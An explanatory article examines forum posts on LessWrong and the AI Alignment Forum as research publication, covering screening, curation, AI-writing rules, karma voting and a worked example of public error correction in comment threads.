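# Forum Posts as Research Publication on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

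## The two forums and what publication is supposed to do

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked discussion websites where researchers publish much of their work on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act according to human values. LessWrong is a public site that covers many subjects besides AI. The Alignment Forum is for alignment research, and only its small membership can post or comment there without prior approval. A forum post is an article on either site, usually written in the author's own voice and published without prior peer review.

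Some of these posts are as long and technical as papers. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six co-authors published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on both sites. They reported that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could solve directly. The post takes about 32 minutes to read. Readers of both sites vote posts up or down, with some readers' votes counting for more than others', and the resulting score is called karma. The post received 151 karma on LessWrong and 62 on the Alignment Forum, along with 41 comments.

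A reader from outside the field can infer from this that eight people put their names to the text and that voters on balance approved of it, as did the voters whose karma counts on the Alignment Forum. But the argument could still be unsound, or others could have made it years before, and few of the voters may have read to the end. Acceptance by a journal would leave some of the same doubts, though most researchers know roughly what a journal's referees do, while few outsiders know what a karma score is based on.

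### Why the founders chose a forum

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. According to the site's own account, *A Brief History of LessWrong*, activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared the site dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and relaunched it on new software, with full-time developers for the first time.

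Alignment specialists had been using a separate site, the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. It was named after agent foundations, an approach to alignment that studies in theory what an intelligent agent is and how it should reason. The LessWrong team opened a test version of a replacement on 10 July 2018. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explained that the old site was difficult to maintain, hard for newcomers to join, and devoted to a single line of research when people working on different lines needed to talk to each other. The AI Alignment Forum launched officially on 29 October 2018.

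The Alignment Forum's design was a compromise. Researchers wanted a semi-private place for focused technical discussion, but open discussion on LessWrong had been one of the main ways for new people to enter the field. So every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, while the Alignment Forum itself shows only members' comments and LessWrong comments that an authorized person has promoted. The Alignment Forum also keeps its own karma count, which, according to the beta announcement, should track more closely what technical researchers think. One LessWrong user replied that they hated the "explicit status stratification". That is a fair description of a separate score for specialists, but an outsider might find the score useful for the same reason.

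The founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they thought an online forum was more promising because it could offer much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer review, and so help the field settle on good standards and methods. The team repeated the argument in 2021 in *Welcome & FAQ!*, citing immediate publication, easy sharing by link and "distributed rating of quality", which it described as peer review.

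The claim about speed is easy to accept, since readers can criticize a post within minutes of its author finishing it. "More comprehensive" is harder to assess. By the team's 2021 count, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments to the Alignment Forum, or between four and five comments per post. That average includes authors' replies and passing remarks, so it does not show how many posts received the kind of criticism a referee would write. The founders were also stating a hope about a site that had only just opened.

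The Alignment Forum was also meant to make the field easier to enter. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) describes this as a core goal of the design, and the site launched with introductory series of posts on some of the main approaches. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs both sites, estimated that in 2017 a newcomer relying on public material needed more than 200 hours to understand the field well enough to contribute, if it was possible at all, because so much knowledge passed through private conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, it wrote, many people could do so by spending 20 to 30 hours with the best posts. These are Lightcone's own figures, and it was asking for donations, but it also quoted the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who judged in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials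 "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

Lightcone is not a neutral publisher. It describes itself as a leader of the AI safety community, and its other projects include a conference campus in Berkeley and the website of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The Alignment Forum has some outside supervision. As of 2021, a board of independent members and representatives of the main alignment organisations oversaw major decisions.

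### The functions of publication

To judge whether a forum can replace a journal, one needs a list of the things a journal does. Researchers who study scholarly communication have a standard one, which goes back to a 1997 conference paper by Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Scholarly Communication*, restate it in a form that needs little change:

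- Registration puts a claim on record with a date, so that its author can show who had the result first.
- Certification establishes that the registered claim is valid.
- Awareness, which other writers call dissemination, lets researchers find out about new claims.
- Archiving preserves the record over time.

Van de Sompel and his co-authors add a fifth function, rewarding, by which researchers gain standing and careers from what they publish. A traditional journal performs all five functions together. It records the date a manuscript arrives, has referees assess it, and distributes the accepted article. When journals were printed on paper, they left libraries around the world to keep copies.

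In peer review, experts chosen by an editor or conference committee assess a manuscript, normally before publication. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly on a server such as arXiv without peer review. An archival venue is a journal or conference that keeps a permanent, citable version of record.

The functions of publication can be carried out separately. Van de Sompel and colleagues used the example of arXiv, where a physicist's manuscript has a public date and an audience from the first day, and a journal's referees may certify it months later. A second journal that selects papers from arXiv may certify the same manuscript again by a different method. *Biomedical publishing*, an article from 2023, finds that sharing work before anyone has evaluated it is now widely, if not universally, accepted in science. But *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations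 in peer review*, a survey from 2017, notes that many academics still take "published" to mean "peer reviewed", which makes it awkward to name review that comes after publication. Someone who reads a forum post with that meaning in mind will assume it has been reviewed when it has not.

The forums perform the awareness function best, because a post reaches specialists and the wider LessWrong readership at the same time. Lightcone reported almost twice as many visitors to LessWrong in 2025 as in earlier years. Registration is adequate for most purposes, since each post carries a date and its authors' names or usernames. However, authors can revise a post after publishing it, so a dispute over priority would depend on what the post originally said as well as when it was published.

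Archiving on the two forums is less secure than it looks. *Welcome & FAQ!* states the hope that the Alignment Forum would serve as "the archive and library of the field", but the two sites share one database, so a post that appears on both is still a single record kept by one organisation. Habryka confirmed in the discussion under the beta announcement that authors could always withdraw a post by moving it back to drafts. The organisation that runs the sites, Lightcone, also depends on donations. It wrote in December 2025 that it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year, though it promised that LessWrong's content would then end up "in a fine place". Physics journals, by comparison, were already passing their digital content to national libraries by 2004, and arXiv kept copies on separately controlled mirrors. Anyone who cites a forum post for an important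 claim would do well to save a dated copy.

### Certification and its four questions

The forums differ most from a journal in certification, which the literature defines in different ways. Van de Sompel and his co-authors define it as establishing the validity of a claim. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that to accept a scientific statement is to regard it as worth further criticism, with no guarantee that it is true in the short or long term. By this weaker definition, a forum might certify posts quite well, because a post that draws a long and serious argument has clearly been worth criticising. But a high score and many comments may do little to establish that a post's claims are valid, as Van de Sompel's definition requires.

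Roosendaal and colleagues also distinguish two ways of organising the work. In the author system, the author submits a manuscript and the scientific community accepts or rejects it before publication. In the reader system, publication comes first and readers decide afterwards whether to accept the work. The forums are a reader system, and the 2002 paper contains several objections to such systems.

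One concern about publishing without an editorial board is that quality will fall and volume will rise, so readers will need new filters. The forums use karma, promotion to the Alignment Forum and selection by moderators as filters. Another concern is that authors may stay away for fear of public rejection, since a low score stays on the page under their name, whereas a journal rejects papers privately.

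The deepest objection concerns who picks the reviewer. Authors should not choose their own reviewers, and Roosendaal and his co-authors thought that readers could not choose them either. On this view, an editor's real service is to find a competent, independent reviewer and get them to read the manuscript. The Alignment Forum partly answers this objection. Its administrators control who becomes a member, so there is a vetted pool of 50 to 100 people whose reactions carry some weight. But nobody assigns these members to posts. A post on a fashionable subject may attract ten of them, while a difficult proof in an unfashionable area may attract none, and its author has no editor to appeal to.

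It is more useful to ask what someone has checked in a post than whether the post "has been certified". *Biomedical publishing* warns that the journal system conflates trust, quality and impact, and readers can easily make the same mistake with karma. Four separate questions cover most of what a reader wants to know.

1. Is it correct? For a proof, this means that every step follows. For an experiment, it means that the authors did what they describe and that the results support the conclusion they draw. Answering may take a day with pencil and paper or a week of rerunning code.
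2. Is it new? The answer depends on knowing earlier work, including work in academic fields whose members never visit either site. Someone can verify each line of a theorem without knowing that a statistician proved it forty years ago.
3. Does it matter? This is a judgement about consequences, and competent people will disagree about it for good reasons. It also becomes easier with time, which is part of the case for the LessWrong Review, a yearly vote on posts that are at least about a year old.
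4. Has anyone competent read it closely? This is a question about the history of the post, and one can sometimes answer it from the public record without being able to answer the other three.

A post's correctness, novelty and importance can vary independently. A careful explanation of somebody else's theorem may be correct and useful without being new. A proposal for a research programme may be new and important but contain little that anyone can check yet. The Alignment Forum invites both. Its stated rule of thumb is that researchers may post anything they would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, which is a much lower bar than a finished result. The team surveyed 34 early users about what they wanted to read, on a scale where 5 meant a third of all the posts they saw. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions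 4.1, and summaries or clearer explanations of existing work 3.7. Readers who want all of these will presumably vote for good examples of each, so a post's high score on its own is weak evidence of originality.

The fourth question is often the only one an outsider can answer. Someone who cannot follow a proof can still see that a commenter with relevant published work objected to the third lemma and that the author repaired it. That is only partial evidence that the proof is correct, since careful readers miss errors too. "Competent" has to mean competent to judge the claim in question, because an expert on training neural networks may have nothing useful to say about a point of decision theory. A post may have no critical comments because several experts read it and saw no reason to write, or because no expert opened it.

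## How posts are screened, promoted and curated

Most posts on LessWrong go live as soon as their authors publish them. Moderators read a post before it goes live only if its author is new or they have decided to keep checking that author's work. Since March 2026, software has also rejected posts from both new and established authors when it detects too much AI-written text. Once a post is live, moderators may put it on the front page or curate it, and an authorized user may promote it to the Alignment Forum.

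### A new user's first post

A member of the LessWrong team reviews every first post and first comment before it appears. In *LW moderation* (2023), the moderator Ruby described a quality scale on which spam was level 0, anything written by a human was level 1, and earnest or good enough writing was level 2. Moderators used to approve everything from level 2 up, including posts they thought "meh or even bad", which they often then downvoted.

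That changed in the spring of 2023, when many people joined to discuss AI. The moderator Raemon wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that these newcomers seemed less committed to the site's standards of reasoning, and that the team would probably tighten its moderation standards. Ruby thought the right standard depended on how many new people were arriving. A post that moderators accepted in 2022 might therefore have been rejected a year later.

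The team compares a first post to a university application in its notice for newcomers. It says new authors should make their main point clear in the first few paragraphs and answer existing counterarguments, and that posts about AI face a particularly high standard. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists the usual grounds for rejection. For a post about AI, moderators look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence, or a contribution to an earlier discussion. They may also reject a post because its reasoning is muddled, it ignores what others on the site have already written, or its opening does not explain its purpose. Moderators can reject a post for an unclear opening without judging whether the post is true.

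The reviews are quick. One moderator wrote in 2025 that they try to spend a few minutes on each new user and rely on style to save time. Raemon added that when moderators are unsure, they sometimes let a submission in because checking it properly would take too much effort. Readers can infer from a first post's appearance on the site that a moderator looked at it briefly and saw no strong reason to reject it. Moderators also apply a weak test of originality, comparing the post with LessWrong's own discussions rather than the academic literature. Most authors' later posts get less human review than this before they appear.

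Since 2023 LessWrong has kept a public log of rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason. Ruby explained the log as a compromise. Letting everything through for voters to sort would waste many people's time on bad posts, but if the team rejected posts privately, nobody could catch its mistakes, and the moderators often disagreed among themselves. An author who objects to a decision can message the team, raise it in a monthly open discussion or write a post about it, though the team does not promise to change its mind.

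Ruby argued that newcomers should be less afraid to submit under this system, because they get quick feedback from one moderator instead of downvotes from many readers. But the rejected text stays in a public log. During a 2026 dispute over AI-written text, one critic used the log as intended and found that moderators had rejected only about 12 posts by hand for AI writing in six months. Software had made most of the rejections for that reason.

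### Rules on AI-written text

In early 2025, LessWrong was receiving four or five posts a day that its moderators attributed to large language models (LLMs). It responded in March with *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Established users could use a model to help with writing or research if they added significant value beyond what the model produced and vouched for everything they posted. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use any AI text.

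At that rate, a 3,000-word post needs an hour. That is enough time to read the text several times and edit it, but rarely enough to check the sources of a technical argument, so the policy depended mainly on the author's promise to vouch for the content. The moderators made no exceptions for people with disabilities or people writing in a second language. They said that an author's reason for using a model did not make the output better, and that they had no time to investigate individual cases.

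The policy also covered AI agents, which can operate a website without a person at the keyboard. An agent may post only in collaboration with a human user who puts substantial effort into the text and vouches for it. The moderators allowed one exception, which applies if an agent has little-known information and good reason to think it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This part of the policy is still in force.

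The rule about style had more effect than the moderators intended. They admitted a year later that it had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. In March 2026 LessWrong replaced it, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put model-written text in a marked block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The requirement applies to:

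- text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised.

Authors need not mark computer code, text that a model only lightly edited, or text they wrote themselves using facts and arguments a model helped them find. A moderator put the limit of light editing somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

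LessWrong later added that first-time users still face a nearly complete ban. It also advised people who are not fluent in English to write the post in their own language and have a model translate it word for word, without improvements.

The marking is easy to miss because a block differs from the surrounding text mainly in typeface. Several readers could not tell where the sample block in the announcement ended, and another, who follows the site through a feed reader, saw no marking at all.

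### Why authorship matters

The moderators took much of their reasoning from an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text even more than about its words, and that language models, as of 2025, had no such thinking behind their output. TsviBT concludes that their text cannot serve the same purpose in communication as a person's, and that nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

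The moderators adopted a weaker version, which takes no position on whether models think. For their purposes, it was enough that the named author had not written the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to answer that a model wrote the sentence and that, on rereading it, they are not confident at all. The same problem can arise when a model only edits the text, if it adds a qualification or changes a word and the author doesn't notice.

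If no referee has checked an experiment in a forum post and nobody has repeated it, much of the reason to believe the result is that a particular person reports having seen it and will answer questions about it. Authors on LessWrong also often write that something surprised them or seemed wrong. If a language model inserts such a remark, the remark is fabricated evidence.

The argument is weaker where readers can check a claim without trusting anyone. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined a future model that writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and then translates the proof into ordinary prose. If the translation is faithful, it makes little difference who wrote it.

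Neel Nanda objected to the rules on behalf of authors who work closely with a model. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose using samples of his earlier writing as a guide, and then edits the result. He thought the new rules would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI-written, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He expected readers to take the label to mean that a post was not worth their time, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators replied that they had not considered dictation when writing the policy and that light editing of a transcript was fine. One added that the posts Nanda listed all scored zero on the site's AI detector.

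Nanda also suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator refused, saying that people, including users with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, but offered to look at individual posts before publication. Another author's experience partly supports this caution. They had dictated two-thirds of a long series and at first saw little difference between the cleaned-up transcripts and their normal writing. They later found the transcripts "basically useless" as explanations for other people and replaced almost every sentence by hand.

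Given these exceptions, a post without marked blocks may still contain many sentences that a model phrased. The author has taken responsibility for the text by leaving it unmarked, and the detector has not scored it high enough to block it.

Other critics were thinking of research that models largely carry out themselves. One argued that people who automate research well would have to produce a good result and then persuade readers to look at something labelled as AI. The critic thought the good result should be enough, and that the label would send good automated research to other venues. A moderator answered that the rules apply only to the writing, so authors may use models for as much of the research as they like. The moderator also thought that unmarked AI text would bring in far more bad posts than good ones, and doubted that models could yet automate alignment research cheaply enough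 for a human expert's time spent checking and writing up the result to be the main expense. This doubt concerned the models of March 2026, and it loses force as models improve.

Other sites have different rules for AI text. arXiv penalises authors for leaving it unchecked, while the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lets readers decide what to read. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed uses that needed no disclosure, while others said they had substantially edited AI text that they had barely changed. On 3 July 2026 the moderators switched to automatic labels. The site now runs each post through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the result while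 drafting and dispute it.

LessWrong and the EA Forum both now depend on detection software, but an error harms an author more on LessWrong, where the software can reject the post, than on the EA Forum, where it produces a misleading label. One newcomer to LessWrong complained that two other detectors had rated three papers they wrote without AI as 55 to 70 per cent likely to be AI-written. LessWrong's blocks give readers more information than the EA Forum's labels, since they show which passages a model wrote and the labels show only roughly how much of the post it wrote.

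Neither system deals with a person who writes up a model's mistaken research in their own words. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that this could do more harm than posting model-drafted text that the poster has carefully checked.

### The front page and curation

LessWrong separates front-page posts from personal blog posts, which fewer people see. The site has long asked that front-page posts be relevant to many of its readers, avoid depending on current events, and try to explain rather than persuade. A post can meet these criteria, which concern subject and tone, and still be wrong. The decision may not involve a person, since at least one author reported that the site had promoted their post automatically.

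Curation is more selective. A moderator chooses a post and usually explains the choice in a comment, and the site emails the post to subscribers. LessWrong's podcast also includes a reading of every curated post. The choice is a personal recommendation, and the moderator does not have to agree with the post. In the curation notice for TsviBT's essay, for example, the moderator disagreed with how strongly the essay claimed that models have no thinking behind their text.

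*Solar storms* (Croissanthology, March 2026) shows how curation can go wrong. The post described how an eruption from the sun could destroy the large transformers on which electricity grids depend. Each transformer is made for a particular place in the grid and takes two to four years to build. The post recommended a protective device costing about $500,000 per transformer. In a closing note, Croissanthology thanked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, for much of the research. The moderator who curated the post wrote that they liked well-researched factual posts, especially on dangers for which society may be failing to prepare.

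Readers found errors in several parts of it. A diagram drawn by Gemini showed the Earth's magnetic field as a sphere, which is physically impossible, and put high-altitude electric currents in the wrong places. The author wrote that nobody in the United States could order power lines in a dozen states to disconnect at short notice, overlooking the grid operators that cover most of the country. A footnote attributed $225 billion a year in stolen American intellectual property to China, but the report it cited gave that figure for theft by all countries.

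The most serious criticism came from Jeffrey Heninger, who had worked on the physics of fusion plasmas. He sent the post to Jason Derr, a specialist in space plasmas, and reported that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". For example, the author had treated the direction of the incoming magnetic field as a coin toss, although physicists can work out much of it from observation. Heninger agreed that solar activity can seriously affect electricity grids. The author had also written that there was surprisingly little research on the subject, and Derr supplied what he called a sparse reading list, with eleven works.

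The writer Gwern thought that correcting these errors one by one would not solve the underlying problem. If amateurs had found serious mistakes in the parts that were easiest to check, the harder physics and engineering were probably no better. Nobody could tell which claims a person had verified, and checking them all might take as much work as writing the post from scratch. Gwern thought the post should stay off the front page until human experts had approved it.

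A moderator defended the post, saying that almost none of the text was AI-written and that taking facts from a model was not very different from taking them from newspaper articles. Another reader replied that newspapers have fact-checking standards and a reputation to protect. The moderator also thought the post was not much worse, on the relevant points, than the average curated post. If that is right, readers can't assume that anyone has checked the facts in a curated post.

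The rules on AI text would not have caught the problem, because LessWrong exempts human-written text based on a model's research, and Gwern's own proposal, in *LLM acceptable use policy*, also concerns text that a model has written or edited. The author had already run the post through several AI fact-checkers, which did not help.

Croissanthology eventually put a warning at the top, but at least one subscriber had received the post by email without it. The curator responded to complaints by saying that the best number of "misfired curations" is probably not zero, but concluded that curators should think harder about which subjects may contain errors that are difficult to spot, and be clearer about the limits of their own knowledge. A reader suggested, more specifically, being wary of subjects in which LessWrong has almost no experts. By that test, curation is somewhat more reassuring for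 a post on alignment, which many readers know well, than for one on geophysics. Croissanthology promised to consult specialists and announce a corrected version within weeks or months, but in mid-November 2026 *Solar storms* still carried the same warning.

### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

The team's 2021 FAQ describes membership of the Alignment Forum as very selective, and working professionally on alignment is not enough to qualify. People usually join by writing about alignment on LessWrong until members and administrators have promoted enough of their work for the administrators to offer membership. Non-members publish on LessWrong and wait for a member or administrator to promote the post, though they can also message an administrator to ask.

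Outsiders have complained that they cannot tell how posts get promoted. One asked what a post needed beyond being relevant and of high quality, and what an author should do if nobody promoted it. Administrators had said that someone usually considered new posts within a day, but this person still did not know how easily an outsider could take part. Some insiders had missed the explanation too. One member had never noticed the FAQ, which the team kept pinned to the front page.

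Another critic argued that the Alignment Forum was more closed than a journal, because anyone can submit to a journal. An administrator replied that writing a LessWrong post and perhaps sending a message was much less trouble than submitting to a journal. That is true, but a journal's editor gives every author a decision, while the author of an unpromoted post may not know whether anyone considered it.

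What a post's appearance on the Alignment Forum tells the reader depends on whether its author is a member. Members can post without anyone else reading the text first, so the reader is relying on the administrators' earlier opinion of the author. A non-member's post appears only if at least one member or administrator has judged it good enough. This second kind of approval is more useful when the argument is unfamiliar, although the person who gave it may have read the post quickly.

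The people who run the site have doubted whether to keep the Alignment Forum. In 2023 a user found it odd that Alignment Forum posts appeared automatically on LessWrong. If LessWrong's norms applied to those posts, the user argued, researchers would seem to need a grounding in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, before they could post about interpretability. An administrator answered that when the forum began, almost everyone in the field had read the Sequences, and that the founders had never meant it to be the central place for all alignment discussion. Now that the field was much larger, the administrator wished researchers had another forum to go to. The options under consideration were renaming the Alignment Forum, starting a broader site, or shutting the forum down. The forum stayed open, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team was still publishing there in December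 2025.

Some users would have preferred a larger Alignment Forum. One who could not post there complained that decent alignment posts were getting lost on LessWrong, and listed several they thought deserved more attention. Another reader thought one of the listed posts was bad, and said they now skimmed more and read fewer new authors because so many weak posts had appeared lately.

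## Comments and votes as review

After a post is published, any further checking depends on its readers. They can vote in a second or write a comment, which may take an afternoon. Only comments give reasons, so someone deciding whether to trust a post will usually learn more from them than from its score.

### How votes add up

A LessWrong user can give a post or comment a normal vote by clicking once, or a strong vote by holding the button down. Either kind can be up or down. The weight of a vote depends on the voter's own karma, which is the total karma of everything that person has written on the site. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, sets out the scale. These are some of its steps:

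| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Four users with 100,000 karma each could add 52 points to a comment with strong votes, since 4 × 13 = 52. With normal votes, it would take 26 users with at least 1,000 karma, or 52 new users. The total would also be 52 if eight of the 100,000-karma users voted strongly for the comment and four voted strongly against it. A dozen users with 100,000 karma could have produced the 151 karma on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with strong votes.

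A reader can narrow this down by hovering over the score, which shows the number of votes. Readers cannot see who cast them, and administrators look only when they suspect serious abuse, such as fake accounts or mass downvoting.

LessWrong weights votes by karma so that users who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new arrivals. But users can earn karma by writing about any topic. Someone with 10,000 karma from essays on psychology can cast a strong vote worth 9 points on a proof about neural networks, while a mathematician who joined yesterday to point out a mistake in the proof has a vote worth 1. The separate Alignment Forum score reduces this problem because it excludes the votes of most general readers.

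Strong votes matter most where few people vote. *Revisiting the karma system*, a critique posted on the EA Forum, which also weights votes by karma, reports that its author's strong vote was worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen posts. It raises the concern that one or two strong votes can make a comment stand out, and that scores drift upwards over the years, which makes old and new posts hard to compare. Some LessWrong users choose to limit their strong votes. One reported giving fewer as those votes gained weight, and another had stopped altogether, thinking it unethical to exaggerate one's own voice.

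### What a score measures

LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. This is a sensible rule for running a forum, but the resulting scores don't directly measure whether a post is correct. A voter could reasonably upvote an ambitious proof with a gap in it and not upvote a sound but dull replication.

Voters also react to each other's votes. In the discussion under *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one user described voting to move a comment toward the score it should have. If two comments both deserved about 10 points and one already had 18, this user might strongly downvote that one to bring it down to 10, only because they thought earlier voters had been too generous.

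In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to comments, for agreement, so voters can reward a comment as a good contribution and separately record that they think it is wrong. This also helps people who don't know the subject. One user liked being able to upvote an expert's explanation without having to judge whether it was true.

Some users doubted that the two judgements would stay separate. One critic, who had wanted the labels "true" and "false", doubted that people would use "agree" and "disagree" to assess truth. Another user worried that a disagree button would satisfy the urge to object, so fewer people would write out what was wrong. That would be a loss, because readers can check an objection only if it is written out. Agreement votes also apply only to comments, so an outsider cannot tell whether a post's voters believed it.

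Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first yearly LessWrong Review, which judged posts some time after they had received their karma. One user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its total in the Review vote, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Excluding one outlier, a post that voters had marked down heavily because of its author, raised the correlation to 0.425. On these numbers, karma accounts for roughly 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in the later vote.

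The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much weaker above that. A user suggested that high scores attract further votes. Another possible reason is that every vote before June 2018 counted at the voter's full strength, which may have inflated the scores of the most popular posts. The comparison covers only posts that someone had nominated as worth a second look, so the correlation across all posts could well be higher. But the later voters came from the same community, and many had probably voted on the posts the first time. Their later votes are useful evidence of lasting interest but only indirect evidence of correctness.

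### Following an objection through a thread

A comment thread has several advantages over a referee's report. Anyone can read an objection on LessWrong and judge whether the author's answer deals with it, whereas a referee usually writes in confidence for an editor, and readers see only the resulting article. Critics don't need an invitation to comment, although moderators check a newcomer's first comment. They write under their own names or stable pseudonyms, so readers can look up what else they have written. An author who accepts an objection can correct the post the same day.

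Commenters on *Circuits in Superposition*, a mathematical post about neural networks, did much of what a referee would do. A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Earlier work had shown how a network could carry out simple logical operations, such as AND, on features stored this way. By November 2024, a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had published the post, which extended the method to whole small neural networks.

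The team imagined T small networks, each with n parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does). They argued that one large network could do the work of all T if no more than k were in use at a time. The large network would need about k × T × n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The small networks share the same space, so each picks up noise from the others. The authors therefore had to show that the noise stays small through every layer, or stage, of the large network. They argued by induction: there is no noise at the start, and if there is little at one layer, there is little at the next. They wrote that they would "(sort-of)" prove this, and told readers they could skip the mathematics, which filled the bottom half of the post.

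One reader questioned the estimate of the noise reaching each neuron. Most of the small networks are idle at any moment, so the reader expected less noise than the authors had calculated. An author misunderstood the question at first, then edited the reply. The spaces assigned to the small networks are not at right angles to each other, so an active network leaks a little into the spaces of idle ones. The reader wrote out the sum term by term, saw where the authors' estimate came from, and dropped the objection.

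Linda Linsefors raised a different problem, which proved serious. She got the same noise as the authors for a single layer, but found that it grew too much from one layer to the next, which would make the induction fail. She added that Lucius Bushnaq, one of the post's authors, had suggested another arrangement that seemed to work, and offered to send the details to anyone who wanted them before publication.

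The correction appeared on 30 June 2025 in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025), which confirmed that the original calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. A small network's weights stay in the large network even when the small network is idle. Active networks leak noise into idle ones at the first layer, and at the second layer the idle networks' weights can carry that noise back into the active ones.

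Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer contains T small networks, each with d neurons per layer. In the new post's simplified setting, each layer would multiply unchecked noise by about √(Td/D). Superposition aims to fit in more small networks than there is separate room for, so Td is larger than D and the factor is above 1. If Td were 100 times D, the noise would grow tenfold at every layer, and an error of 0.01 would reach 1 after two layers.

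Linsefors and Bushnaq fixed this by giving each small network only a small share of the large network's neurons, with as little overlap as possible between any two small networks. They also required that small disturbances not affect idle networks. A neuron used only by idle networks then stays at zero and blocks the noise.

In the worst case, this design lets the large network hold up to about D²/(k²d²) small ones, again ignoring logarithmic factors. D² and d² are the numbers of parameters in one layer of the large and small networks, so capacity still depends on parameters, as the original post concluded. But the limit now falls as 1/k², rather than as 1/k in the original formula. Linsefors also built a small example by hand to check the mathematics. She found that the mathematics relied on vague assumptions about the small networks, which mattered once she tried to make one work.

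On 12 August 2025, a notice at the top of the original post said that some of the mathematics was wrong but the main conclusions had changed little, and directed readers to the corrected version. Technical discussion continued in the comments on *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up from December 2025, where an author explained to a reader that the design already spread certain signals over six pairs of neurons each, and that using more would break an assumption in the error calculation.

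A good referee might have made both objections to the original post. Here the public could also see which one failed and which one succeeded, and the person who found the error helped to repair it. But the process was much slower than the software allows. The faulty argument stood for at least seven months before the corrected version appeared, and the notice came six weeks after that. In January and February 2025, at least three other posts linked to the original, including a list of research directions that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to support. Until August, a reader who followed one of those links would have learned of the problem only from the comments. The mistake was in the half of the post that readers were told they could skip, so many of those who voted for it may never have looked at the faulty step.

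### Who reads the details

Linsefors happened to be interested in the problem and able to do the calculation, but no editor had assigned her to the post. Experts on the forums have no duty to read anything, so another post might not have had such a reader.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that comments were a good way to check technical work. In a discussion of whether the field needed formal review, he wrote that commenters on the two sites did not seem very good at engaging with the details of posts. He also thought that typical commenters did not know enough about machine learning to judge the details of machine learning papers. He expected that if the sites organised more reviews, people would repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

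Another participant also saw that forum commenters discuss the importance of a piece of work much more than its methods, whereas academic referees usually consider both. A small review project in 2021 tried to add more discussion of methods.

Shah had also argued that reviewers would need to be better reasoners than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers would only need to make different mistakes from the authors, as two equally careful people often do. Shah accepted this but still did not expect reviewers to catch much. The *Circuits in Superposition* thread supports the reply, since Linsefors only needed to check a step the authors had got wrong.

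Shah's own record was some evidence against his main doubt. When a moderator suggested that he could write good reviews but was too busy, he answered that he had written several technical reviews in comments over the previous six months or so. At least a few people, then, do write detailed reviews. Shah guessed, however, that his were of little value to anyone except the posts' authors, because he had written them for particular people. The research he was most optimistic about usually appeared as papers, and he sent his comments on those privately. He estimated that public comments would take perhaps ten times as much work, since he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

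A post with no technical comments may still have had a detailed review. The moderator noted that review sometimes happens in a private document before the author publishes. Readers can't see it unless the author describes it, so it is worth looking in the acknowledgements for anyone who commented on a draft, and asking the author what those people checked.

### Authors as moderators

Authors on LessWrong can also remove criticism. A user with more than 50 karma can moderate comments on their own personal blog posts, and one with more than 2,000 can also moderate comments on their own front-page posts. They can delete a comment, delete a whole thread without a trace on the page, or ban a user from one or all of their posts. They must first choose a moderation style, and the strictest, "Reign of Terror", lets authors delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive.

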